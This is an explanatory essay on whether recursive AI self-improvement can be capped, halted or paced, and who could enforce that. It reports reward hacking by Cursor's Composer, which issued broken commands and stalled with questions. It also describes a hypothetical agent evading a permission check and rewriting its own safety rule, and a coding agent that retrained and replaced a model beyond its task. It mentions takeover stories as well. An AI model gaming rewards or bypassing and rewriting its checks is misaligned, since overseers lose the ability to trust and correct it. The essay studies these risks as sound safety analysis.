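# Whether AI self-improvement can justifiably be capped or halted, and who could stop it

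## What it means for an AI system to learn, modify itself and build a successor

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is any process in which an AI system helps make itself or its successor more capable. Its most far-reaching form is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one in turn. Self-improvement was a topic for theorists for decades, but became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI companies began to hand parts of their own research to their models. People disagree widely about whether it should have a limit. Some conclude that nobody can defend any particular stopping level. Some want developers to halt until they can show that the process is safe, some want developers to slow down together, and others see no need for a special limit. They disagree partly because the word "improvement" covers several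 quite different things.

### Training, fixed weights and learning after release

Most current AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, of which there are usually billions. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error (the gradient), and makes those changes. In a variant called reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. The model can then use anything a user puts in the prompt, but its weights do not change, and by default it keeps nothing from a conversation once the conversation is over.

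Learning after release means updating a system from new experience once it is in use, instead of leaving its weights fixed. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, does this with its model Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the updated model, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may use different versions in the morning and evening. In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

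Those are modest gains, and the same training also produced unwanted behaviour. The pipeline at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers found both problems and changed how they calculated the reward. A safety test before release covers one version of a model, and a version of Composer can last less than a day.

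### Three routes to a more capable system

Cursor's engineers built that loop and they run it. Self-modification is narrower. It is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code, tools or training process. Much self-modification gives a system no new abilities. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. The dispute is over capability-expanding self-modification, which lets a system do things it could not do before, rather than repairs or changes of style.

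An AI system can become more capable through updates to its weights, through changes to the code and tools around a fixed model, or through research that produces a successor, meaning a new model that an earlier one wholly or partly built. All three routes are in use in 2026, but some are much more mature than others.

Composer is the commercial example of updated weights, and people are in charge of updating them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model update its own weights. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite those weights. They blocked gradients, so every new value came from the model's own reasoning. Before the model submitted an edit, the surrounding software tested it once on problems the session could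 not read. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit and left its weights unchanged. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

At least part of the 6.6-point gain seems to come from fixing a fault in the original model, which sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of room to answer (in one case it wrote the same sentence 549 times). The edited model did so less often. Every session started from the original weights, so an improved model never carried out the next improvement.

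Changes around a fixed model are easier to make. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or searching files. Engineers can change that software, or let the agent change it, without changing the model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents an external memory for verdicts on their past work and for later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent's success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Agents with the memory also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. None of this involved changing the model's weights. The memories remained useful with a different model, so an organisation could pass on what one agent had learned as data.

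Some systems go beyond memory and rewrite program code. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that revises the code organising its own work but still depends on outside benchmarks and criteria that people designed. Developers can, to some extent, adapt an agent by changing its surroundings instead of its weights, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two approaches under a shared test protocol. A limit on weight updates alone would still let developers adapt agents by changing their surroundings.

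Research on a successor model is the route that could have the largest effect and the one where people still do the most work. Making a new model involves choosing a design, preparing data, writing training code, running experiments and judging the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, delegates a growing share of this work to AI systems. It also states that no system can yet design and develop its own successor autonomously, and that such a system is not inevitable. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the trend could lead to each version of Claude building the next without human involvement.

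The routes can also overlap. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, the security company Irregular describes a controlled experiment in which a coding agent, told only to fix an application, retrained and replaced the application's model. The same model would also power future copies of the agent.

### Local, persistent and recursive change

Changes to the same part of a system can differ in how long they last and whether they affect later changes. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use these differences to distinguish three forms of self-improvement. Local improvement revises behaviour within one episode, and the change does not last beyond it. Persistent adaptation carries a change over into later work. Recursive development alters the procedures that generate, evaluate or accept future changes.

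To make the difference more exact, they write the lasting state of a system at round $t$ as $S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$, where $B_t$ is the hardware and basic execution software, $A_t$ is the agent's stored memory, skills, tools and workflows, and $\theta_t$ is the model's weights. An updater $U_t$ proposes changes, an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice among them, and the selected change turns $S_t$ into $S_{t+1}$. Local improvement leaves $S_t$ unchanged. Persistent adaptation changes part of it, such as $A_t$ in the memory experiment or $\theta_t$ in Composer. Recursive development changes $U_t$ or $J_t$. On this reading, the weight-editing experiment was not yet recursive, because the same unedited model served as the updater throughout.

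Gong and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a coding agent that gets around a permission check. Suppose the agent does it with a short script.

If the agent runs the script once and keeps nothing, the failure is confined to that task. The appropriate limits are tight permissions and a check on the agent's actions during the task, and nothing remains in the agent to remove afterward.

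If the agent saves the script as a reusable skill, the same failure persists. The agent uses the script again in later tasks because it earned a good score, but the circumstances that might have helped someone notice the problem are gone. A model that later trains on records of those tasks may pick up the same shortcut. Watching each task is no longer enough, so somebody has to test the script before the agent may keep it, record where it came from, and be able to trace whatever came to depend on it. Deleting the original would not remove its copies or anything derived from it.

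Suppose the agent revises the rule that decides which scripts it may save, and the new rule skips the security check. This change affects every script saved afterwards, whereas a single bad script affects only the tasks that use it. Testing individual scripts helps little when the agent can rewrite the test. Gong and colleagues conclude that approval of such changes must stay with an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. They also warn that a second AI system may be a poor choice for this role if it shares the first one's blind spots.

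In general, they recommend that safeguards grow with a change's scope, persistence and potential to spread, and they say outright that the aim is not to prevent self-improvement. They also insist that these distinctions are not levels of intelligence. A fairly weak system might be free to rewrite its own update procedure while a very strong one has no lasting memory. A limit on how capable a system may become is therefore separate from a limit on how far it may change its own development, and a developer could comply with either one while breaking the other.

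### From the child machine to seed AI

The idea of recursive development came long before anyone could build it. The mathematician Alan Turing said in 1947 that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience". In 1950 he proposed that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it, which would take about as much work as educating a human child. This child machine would learn, but Turing did not propose that it would design other machines.

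In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

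The definition guarantees that the first machine designs better than people do, but not that each generation improves on the last by as much as the one before. As Yampolskiy recounts, the philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise explicitly, that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next generation. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, and his own version of the argument assumes it.

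In the 2000s the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for a system that would start such a process by improving its own ability to improve, not just its performance at some task. Yampolskiy says that a system with this property "gets better at getting better".

Whether RSI has begun depends on which of these descriptions one uses. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic says the field has not reached it yet, and Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The companies may disagree more about the word than about the facts. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that develops its successor with full autonomy, while Gong and colleagues count any process in which an AI system helps improve the mechanisms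 behind its future capabilities. Anyone drafting a rule against RSI would have to choose a definition, and the wider one plausibly covers work that AI companies already do every day.

### Cap, halt and pacing

Proposals to restrain self-improvement come in three main forms. A cap sets a fixed level of capability or autonomy that improvement may not exceed. One example would be a rule that no AI system may ever run the development of a new model without a person approving each stage. A halt stops self-improvement, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Pacing deliberately slows improvement, without fixing a final level, so that safety work and oversight can keep up, for example through a compulsory waiting period between models.

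All of these differ from a threshold, which is a measured level of capability that triggers a duty, such as a review, stronger security or a stop. Unlike a cap, which nobody may exceed, a threshold that triggers a review lets a developer continue once the review is done.

Public statements often mix the forms. In June 2026, according to Scientific American, Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Slowing development is pacing and pausing it is a halt, but Anthropic gave the same reason for both, to let social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) keep up with the technology. Having an option is also weaker than committing to use it. Each form needs its own defence. Someone who proposes a cap has to explain why it sits at that level and not a little higher or lower. Someone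 who proposes a conditional halt can leave the final level open but has to say what evidence would end the halt. Someone who proposes pacing has to say how much slowing is enough.

Whether a halt to AI self-improvement can be justified depends on the risks, the benefits and whether there is a defensible place to set a limit. Who could impose a halt is a separate question. It depends on who can see what developers are doing and who has the power to compel them, whether that is a company's own management and staff, a government or an international body. A government able to shut down a data centre, for example, may still have no good account of when it should. How easily anyone could stop self-improvement also depends heavily on how the system improves. Training a new model at the highest level of capability takes large clusters of computers, which are hard to hide. But the weight-editing sessions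 with the largest gains each took a few hours on a single processor, and an agent's saved memory is data that someone can copy.

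## The case that no stopping level can be defended

Some people believe that nobody can justify the exact level of a cap, and that a system able to learn should therefore be free to go on improving. They mostly express the view in passing, in interviews and short remarks. The following version of the argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers who come closest to it defends every step:

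1. A system that can learn has no built-in ceiling at the human level.
2. Its capability rises by degrees, with no natural break.
3. Any level that people choose as a stopping point is therefore arbitrary.
4. There is no scientific reason to stop at an arbitrary level.
5. So nobody can defend any stopping level.

The conclusion would rule out every cap, though not pacing.

### The nearest published statements

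In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, saw "no inherent reason" why a machine could not substantially improve itself. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage, in which he said the program would need a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had written programs with a real capacity for self-improvement. Like I. J. Good's 1965 argument, this was a forecast, not a case against limits. Minsky left open whether people could keep control of such machines or would want to.

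His remark is also hard to reconcile with the idea that capability has no natural break. In the part that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky wrote that "it is hard to say how close we are to this threshold", meaning the point at which programs become able to improve themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann similarly thought that machines that build other machines have a critical size, below which each builds something simpler than itself and above which each can build something more complex. If either man was right, there is a natural boundary, and a cap just below it would not be arbitrary, though neither gave a way to locate it in advance.

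Self-improvement may have a ceiling. The AI researcher Hall points out that if people can eventually build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either could keep improving without limit. Yampolskiy also treats it as an open question whether improvement has an upper bound. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving systems for more than thirty years, is more confident. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. The argument depends only on there being no ceiling at the human level, which seems likely, since the limits of human intelligence come from human biology and computers do not share them.

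The best recent support for the idea that intelligence has no natural break comes from Richard Socher, whose company Recursive is trying to build AI that improves itself with very little human help. When Thought Economics asked him where superintelligence begins, he doubted that there was "a single line". He pictures intelligence as a volume in a space with many dimensions, such as language, vision, movement and social skill, and holds that no single dimension is necessary or sufficient. A system may be far ahead of people on one dimension and far behind on another, so "human level" does not pick out one point. In a talk the same year, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) listed ten such areas, including survival and replication, and argued that AI remains far from the upper bounds. People might well want to limit an AI's ability to survive and replicate whatever they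 decide about vision or language, so having many dimensions makes a single cap harder to define but does not rule out narrower ones.

*Machine Self-awareness*, a 2010 Scientific American article, comes nearer to the conclusion that nobody should set a limit. It reports that some people wonder whether humans should govern self-improving machines at all, and quotes Will Wright, designer of the Sims computer games: "Who says that evolution isn't supposed to go this way?" Wright also asked whether the dinosaurs should have passed laws to stop mammals from growing bigger and taking over more of the planet.

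This argument is weak because evolution has no intended direction. The fact that one kind of creature tends to displace another does not show that it should. Dinosaurs would also have had good reason to pass such a law if they could. Wright was not recommending the outcome either, and told the magazine that the prospect of machines designing better machines without humans had always scared him more than many other dangers.

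### The benefits that a cap would give up

A stronger case against stopping rests on what people would lose, rather than on boundaries. The engineer Hod Lipson said in the 2010 article that machines that learn are most useful where their designers cannot foresee what will happen, and people would lose most from a limit on learning in those places. The largest possible loss is in medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

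His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which is what a permanent cap below that level would amount to. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the project succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With $x$ as the probability of failure, building increases life expectancy when

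$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at about 33%. The model also assumes that the value of a life grows in proportion to its length, but Bostrom accepts that many people do not value their lives this way. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When he allows for such caution, the model's optimal waits are somewhat longer.

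The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom counts only people alive now, which leaves the loss of all future generations out of the calculation. Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of those exposed to it, and suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Bostrom says that he is leaving future people for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Haggstrom regards this as avoiding responsibility for the conclusion. The omission matters a great deal here, because people alive today would lose the most from a permanent cap, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from living.

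Even on Bostrom's terms, the argument tells against stopping forever and not against stopping. In a second model he lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, and that the yearly risk of death is $m_0$ before superintelligence and $m_1$ after it. The best time to wait is then

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

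or no time at all if this comes out negative. Waiting saves lives as long as the fall in the danger outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year, a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of about eight months and a starting risk of 50% about nine years. At 5% the formula recommends no delay. Bostrom's practical advice is to move quickly until the technology exists and then be ready to pause before putting it to full use, when researchers can study the actual system.

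### Who would hold the power

Someone has to enforce a cap, and the enforcer might be more dangerous than the AI it restrains. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. A government might exempt its own military, moving AI research into secret programmes with less public oversight. Enforcing a halt might require controls strong enough to push society towards totalitarianism. Temporary measures can also become permanent. If a single international body decided when to resume, and the people with influence over it were always fairly young and healthy, they might always have a reason to wait a little longer. Under a tightly enforced worldwide ban, nobody could continue the work elsewhere and show that the ban was a mistake.

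A related argument is that forbidding others to catch up gives power to whoever has the best AI. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote that people should not try to slow recursive self-improvement, but "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". In the same thread, which Willison (2026) quotes, he proposed to those who do want a slowdown that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company would build up a dangerous lead. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for its own research while planning to hinder others who tried the same. He thought a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should first restrict its own staff's use of that model.

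This is a fair test of sincerity, but the rule would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A rival could use the top-ranked model to build a better one, and the restriction would pass to the rival only after the frontier had moved. The proposal would probably do more to narrow the gaps between the leading companies than to slow them, which suits Howard's aim better than that of the people he was addressing. It also depends on the leader accepting that others may overtake it, which competition between developers makes hard.

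The danger of concentrated power is not clearly a reason to have no cap. Without one, the company whose AI improves fastest might gain the kind of lead Howard fears. His complaint about Anthropic concerns a company that is still improving its models without an imposed cap. These arguments bear on who should control a limit and how others could hold them to account, but they do not show that every level is equally good.

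### The research community's defence

Many researchers who work on self-improvement think it is too early to worry much about a limit, which is different from claiming that no limit can be defended. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in Rio de Janeiro. The organisers expected more than 500 people, and Tencent and Meta sponsored it. Before the event, the magazine Foom asked why the proposal and website gave so little space to safety. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, agreed that the organisers could make the emphasis clearer, since nobody wants a powerful AI to get out of control. But he said they saw RSI as "being at an early stage" and wanted to encourage a wide range of methods. He added that research on its safety would be very welcome.

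David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that the work was "unconscionable". He complained that researchers were treating RSI like an obscure mathematical problem with no consequences for society.

Zhuge's defence is reasonable for many of the methods on the programme, which include ways to store experience or undo a bad update. It fits less well with how the organisers described the field. On the workshop's website, ICLR (2026) presented RSI as "no longer a speculative vision" but a practical engineering problem. In the official abstract, ICLR (2026) described RSI as moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". The abstract sorts contributions under five headings, none of them safety, although it mentions governing the improvement process. The website has a sixth heading for alignment, security and safety. If the reason for not stopping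 is that the work is at an early stage, that reason weakens as the work advances, and anyone who relies on it has accepted that a stopping point could make sense later.

### Why a gradual scale can still have a limit

The reconstructed argument wrongly infers from the lack of a natural boundary that there is no reason to stop. Speed limits are useful even though they have no natural boundary either. A moving car's energy rises smoothly with the square of its speed, so it has 44% more at 60 kilometres per hour than at 50, with no threshold in between. A town council that sets a limit of 50 cannot show that 50 is better than 49 or 51, but it can easily show that 50 is better than 150 on a street with a school. Having an exact number is also useful in itself, because drivers need to know how fast they may go and the police need to know when to stop them.

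A stopping level can therefore be arbitrary in two senses. In the weaker sense, nobody has a reason to prefer it to the levels close to it. Most legal limits are arbitrary in this way, and it does little harm. In the stronger sense, nobody has a reason to prefer it to any other level, however distant. A gradual scale makes a level arbitrary only in the weaker sense, but the conclusion that no level can be defended requires the stronger one.

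This argument has the form of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so by repetition a single grain should be a heap too. Applied to AI, the reasoning is that if one generation of a system is acceptable, a slightly better one must be too, and so on without end. The same reasoning works just as well in reverse. If some very advanced generation would be too dangerous, so would the slightly weaker one before it, and so on back to a pocket calculator. Because the reasoning supports unlimited improvement and a total ban equally well, it can't justify either.

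No scientific finding can by itself establish the level at which AI self-improvement should stop, just as none can establish that a council should set a speed limit of 50. Research can estimate how likely an accident is at each speed and how bad it would be. The reason to slow down is practical, because it depends on both those estimates and the value people place on their lives and their time. Similarly, a researcher may have every scientific reason to see what the next generation of an AI system can do, and society may still have a better practical reason not to let anyone find out yet.

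A defender of the argument can answer that councils have accident statistics, while nobody has comparable figures for self-improving AI. This objection is about missing evidence, and it is better than the objection that capability has no sharp boundaries. How much it weakens the case for a stopping level depends on how far the lack of evidence changes where that level should be set.

### A worked example

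To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each new generation of an AI system brings 1 unit of benefit, and losing control of it would do 100 units of harm. The probability of losing control is 0.2% for the first generation and doubles with each new one. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the harm.

| Generation | Probability of losing control | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
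|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The first three generations are worth building and the fourth is not, so the developer has good reason to stop after the third. No later generation could make up for the fourth, because the expected loss keeps rising while the benefit stays the same. The stopping point is where the expected loss overtakes the benefit, even though capability has no natural break anywhere in the example.

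In general, if the benefit is $B$, the cost is $L$ and the starting probability is $p$, generation $n$ is worth building as long as

$$p \cdot 2^{\,n-1} \cdot L < B.$$

Because the risk doubles with each generation, even a large error in the estimates moves the stopping point by only a few generations. If the starting probability is four times higher, at 0.8%, the developer should stop after the first generation. If it is four times lower, at 0.05%, the developer should stop after the fifth. Either error moves the stopping point by two generations, as would a fourfold error in the cost. If safety work halves the risk, one more generation becomes worthwhile.

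In this example, underestimating the risk does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the developer stops after the third generation, but the risk was four times higher than estimated. The second and third generations then had expected losses of 1.6 and 3.2 against benefits of 1 each, so building them was a net loss of 2.8. If the risk was instead four times lower, the developer has missed the fourth and fifth generations, which would have brought a net gain of only 0.8. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should use the average starting probability, 0.425%, and stop after the second generation. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a reason to stop earlier here.

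The answer depends on the assumption that risk grows faster than benefit. If the benefits doubled as well, or the risk stayed at 0.2%, every generation would be worth building. The strongest case for unlimited improvement would therefore dispute this assumption, and Socher's argument does. He assumes that any system has a fixed number of weak points and that AI will make the cost of attacking each one fall towards zero. A defender with equally capable AI could then try every attack first and protect against it, so a world with several superintelligences would have a risk of catastrophe close to zero.

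If that were right, the doubling in the example would be unrealistic. But the argument addresses the effort of finding a weakness much more than the effort of fixing it. A laboratory that designs a vaccine in an afternoon still has to make billions of doses and get people to take them. Socher is also thinking of people who misuse AI against others who also have it. A system that its own developers cannot control is a different case, which he mostly treats as implausible, asking why greater intelligence should bring a greater wish to kill. Nobody knows how the risk changes from one generation to the next, which makes the stopping point uncertain but does not show that there is none.

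The example also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A developer who builds all three generations runs a total risk of losing control of about 1.4%, which many people would consider far too high if losing control meant human extinction. They could express this by setting the harm from losing control at 10,000 instead of 100. Even the first generation would then have an expected loss of 20, and nobody should build it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but stressed that any such estimate is very speculative. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles. A company may therefore set its stopping point later than the public would want, even if both agree on the probabilities.

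The original argument is right only that nobody can name an exact stopping level now and defend it for good. Stopping can still be rational if that level is revised as people learn more. Bostrom reaches a similar result when he adds safety tests to his model. The developer starts out not knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or something in between. The system fails each test with a probability equal to the true risk, so a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly and a fairly safe one mostly passes. The best plan is then a rule that has the developer go ahead sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. The tests are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome if the decision-maker is willing and able to act on a bad result.

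## The case for a halt until self-improvement is shown to be safe

Revising a stopping point based on test results only works if a developer can still stop after a bad result. People who want a halt doubt that anyone could once AI systems are building their own successors. They want developers to stop first and resume only when somebody has shown that the process is safe.

### Why the proof should come first

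One reason for a halt is that a mistake might be permanent. On 14 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned governments and AI developers in an open letter that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect generations to come (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). Türk meant the race towards more powerful AI in general, but the point applies especially to recursive self-improvement (RSI). A developer that halts unnecessarily loses time and can start again, whereas one that wrongly goes ahead may create something that nobody can switch off. Still, although humanity can reverse a halt, the loss would be permanent for anyone who died during it of a disease that AI would have cured.

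Supporters of a halt also expect AI self-improvement to outrun human understanding. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. He argues that people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems that improve themselves or build their successors autonomously. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says most experts hold this view but cites no survey. He has some support from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom the institute quotes as writing in September that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that developers should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

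Asking a person to approve each step may not help much. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. Experienced judges already tend to defer to such systems, even though the systems are fairly simple and the judges know the setting well. People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argued for an even more capable successor, and they might keep approving steps long after they had stopped understanding them.

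The rest of the case concerns the burden of proof. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that Türk, in his letter, objected to letting any single company choose the risks that everyone else has to live with. Supporters of a halt conclude that developers must show the process is safe before starting it, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. Governments already treat new medicines this way. Who bears the burden matters most when evidence is scarce. A defender of unlimited improvement can cite the lack of accident statistics against any stopping level, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, the same lack is a reason not to begin.

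### Who asks for what

According to Mark Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Türk's letter called for countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have done the work needed to make it safe. Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, endorsed the request on 28 September. The limit would be temporary and fairly loose. It need not end all use of AI in AI research, and the request doesn't specify how much use is too much. Türk probably chose the word "limit" deliberately, because he had been willing to call for a ban on another technology. A week before the letter, he had joined calls for the urgent prohibition of weapons that kill without human involvement, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* (2026).

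The fullest proposal for who should judge safety is the *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). Three AI governance organisations, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published it on 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, and 22 organisations had signed it by 28 September. The signatories urge governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". They object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use those limits as the starting point for a common threshold, and independent experts to verify it. An authority with legal powers would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements. This would include systems that a company uses only internally, which matters for RSI because an AI system could design its successor without the company releasing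 either. The signatories leave the level of the threshold to negotiation.

On the same day, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to take the stricter step of halting development of the most dangerous capabilities, RSI in particular. He did not say what would end the halt. He also wanted governments to license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system was controllable and safe before developing it, and again before releasing it. In November he called on Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI at once and to push for a law that would bind its competitors too. Such a law would support the call to stop, since a company that expects its rivals to go ahead may see little point in stopping alone, as Conitzer's game theory also suggests.

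A ban on superintelligence differs from a halt to RSI because it forbids a result rather than a method. A company under the ban could let an AI system rewrite its own training process if the outcome stayed below superintelligence, while a company under the halt could still try to reach superintelligence with human researchers. The institute organised a call for such a ban in October 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* summarises the proposal as a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Safety research could never meet the public buy-in condition by itself, because the public might understand the evidence and still say no.

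Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt to the race to build it. No safety test that developers could run today would satisfy them, so the halt they want has no foreseeable end. Part of their reasoning appears in a takeover story in which, as Conitzer describes it, the AI comes to think in concepts that differ from human ones, much as scientific language differs from everyday talk. Safeguards that work by spotting dangerous thoughts then miss them. According to Stuff, Yudkowsky thought in 2023 that people who understood the danger should be willing to enforce a halt by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike if necessary.

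### Three levels of success

All the conditional proposals depend on someone being able to describe what safe RSI would look like. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to do so at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit that had signed the civil society statement a few weeks before. The group's leader wanted a list of specific, concrete and achievable conditions for going ahead. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were also sceptical but carried on, and after two sessions they had a spreadsheet listing a great many conditions.

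Members' conditions ranged from practical steps, such as reducing weaknesses in cybersecurity, to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity and the world. Another condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

One difficulty was deciding what counted as RSI, since AI already speeds up parts of the work. But Conitzer thinks the members disagreed mainly because they were picturing different outcomes. The process might stall and leave AI only somewhat better. If it took off, he sees three levels of possible results.

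At the lowest level, self-improvement produces a much stronger version of today's AI. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through existing connections. Better cybersecurity, including for automated laboratories, would be a sensible precaution.

At the next level, AI acts in the physical world much more directly, so secure computers would no longer be enough. It might run factories that make robots, build more factories, and send out the space probes. People could still follow its reasoning, so they could at least argue with it.

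At the highest level, AI understands the world in a way that people cannot follow. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show a preference about dinner or a walk, but it does not know what moving to another country involves and would not fully understand even after the move. People could be in the same position with an AI that sincerely wanted their opinion. Human approval, which is central to many safety proposals, would then mean very little.

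Conitzer is not convinced by those who think this last level is impossible because humans can understand anything given enough time. He imagines an alien with a poor intuition for ordinary mechanics that could predict the result of any experiment and still never think of the wheel. Physicists may already be in a similar position with quantum theory, able to calculate outcomes but slow to see what the theory makes possible.

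Conitzer does not claim to know which level is likely, and he doubts that anyone has thought about it much. This is why the practical conditions leave him unsatisfied. A country could fix every weakness in its computer systems and still be ready only for the mildest outcome. He would like clarity about the possible outcomes before anyone starts.

One working group is weak evidence. Its members were guests at a safety event and already disliked the idea of RSI, so engineers at an AI company might well have produced a shorter list. But the members had similar worries, and their leader was pressing them for something usable. If they could not agree on what they were guarding against, governments with conflicting interests will probably find it harder to agree.

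### Leaving the safety work to AI

Many people in and around the leading companies hope to avoid this problem by automating alignment research. If humans can't keep up with the systems they are building, AI could do the work of keeping those systems aligned. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind but says that fully automating the work "seems a contradiction in terms".

Suppose people build an AI to do all further alignment research, attach it to a self-improving system, and then step back. If the combined system is not aligned with humanity at that moment, nobody outside it will have any part in correcting it. Building the research AI is therefore the last alignment work people do. Automating the later research doesn't solve the alignment problem for them, because they still have to get this step right with what they know at the handover.

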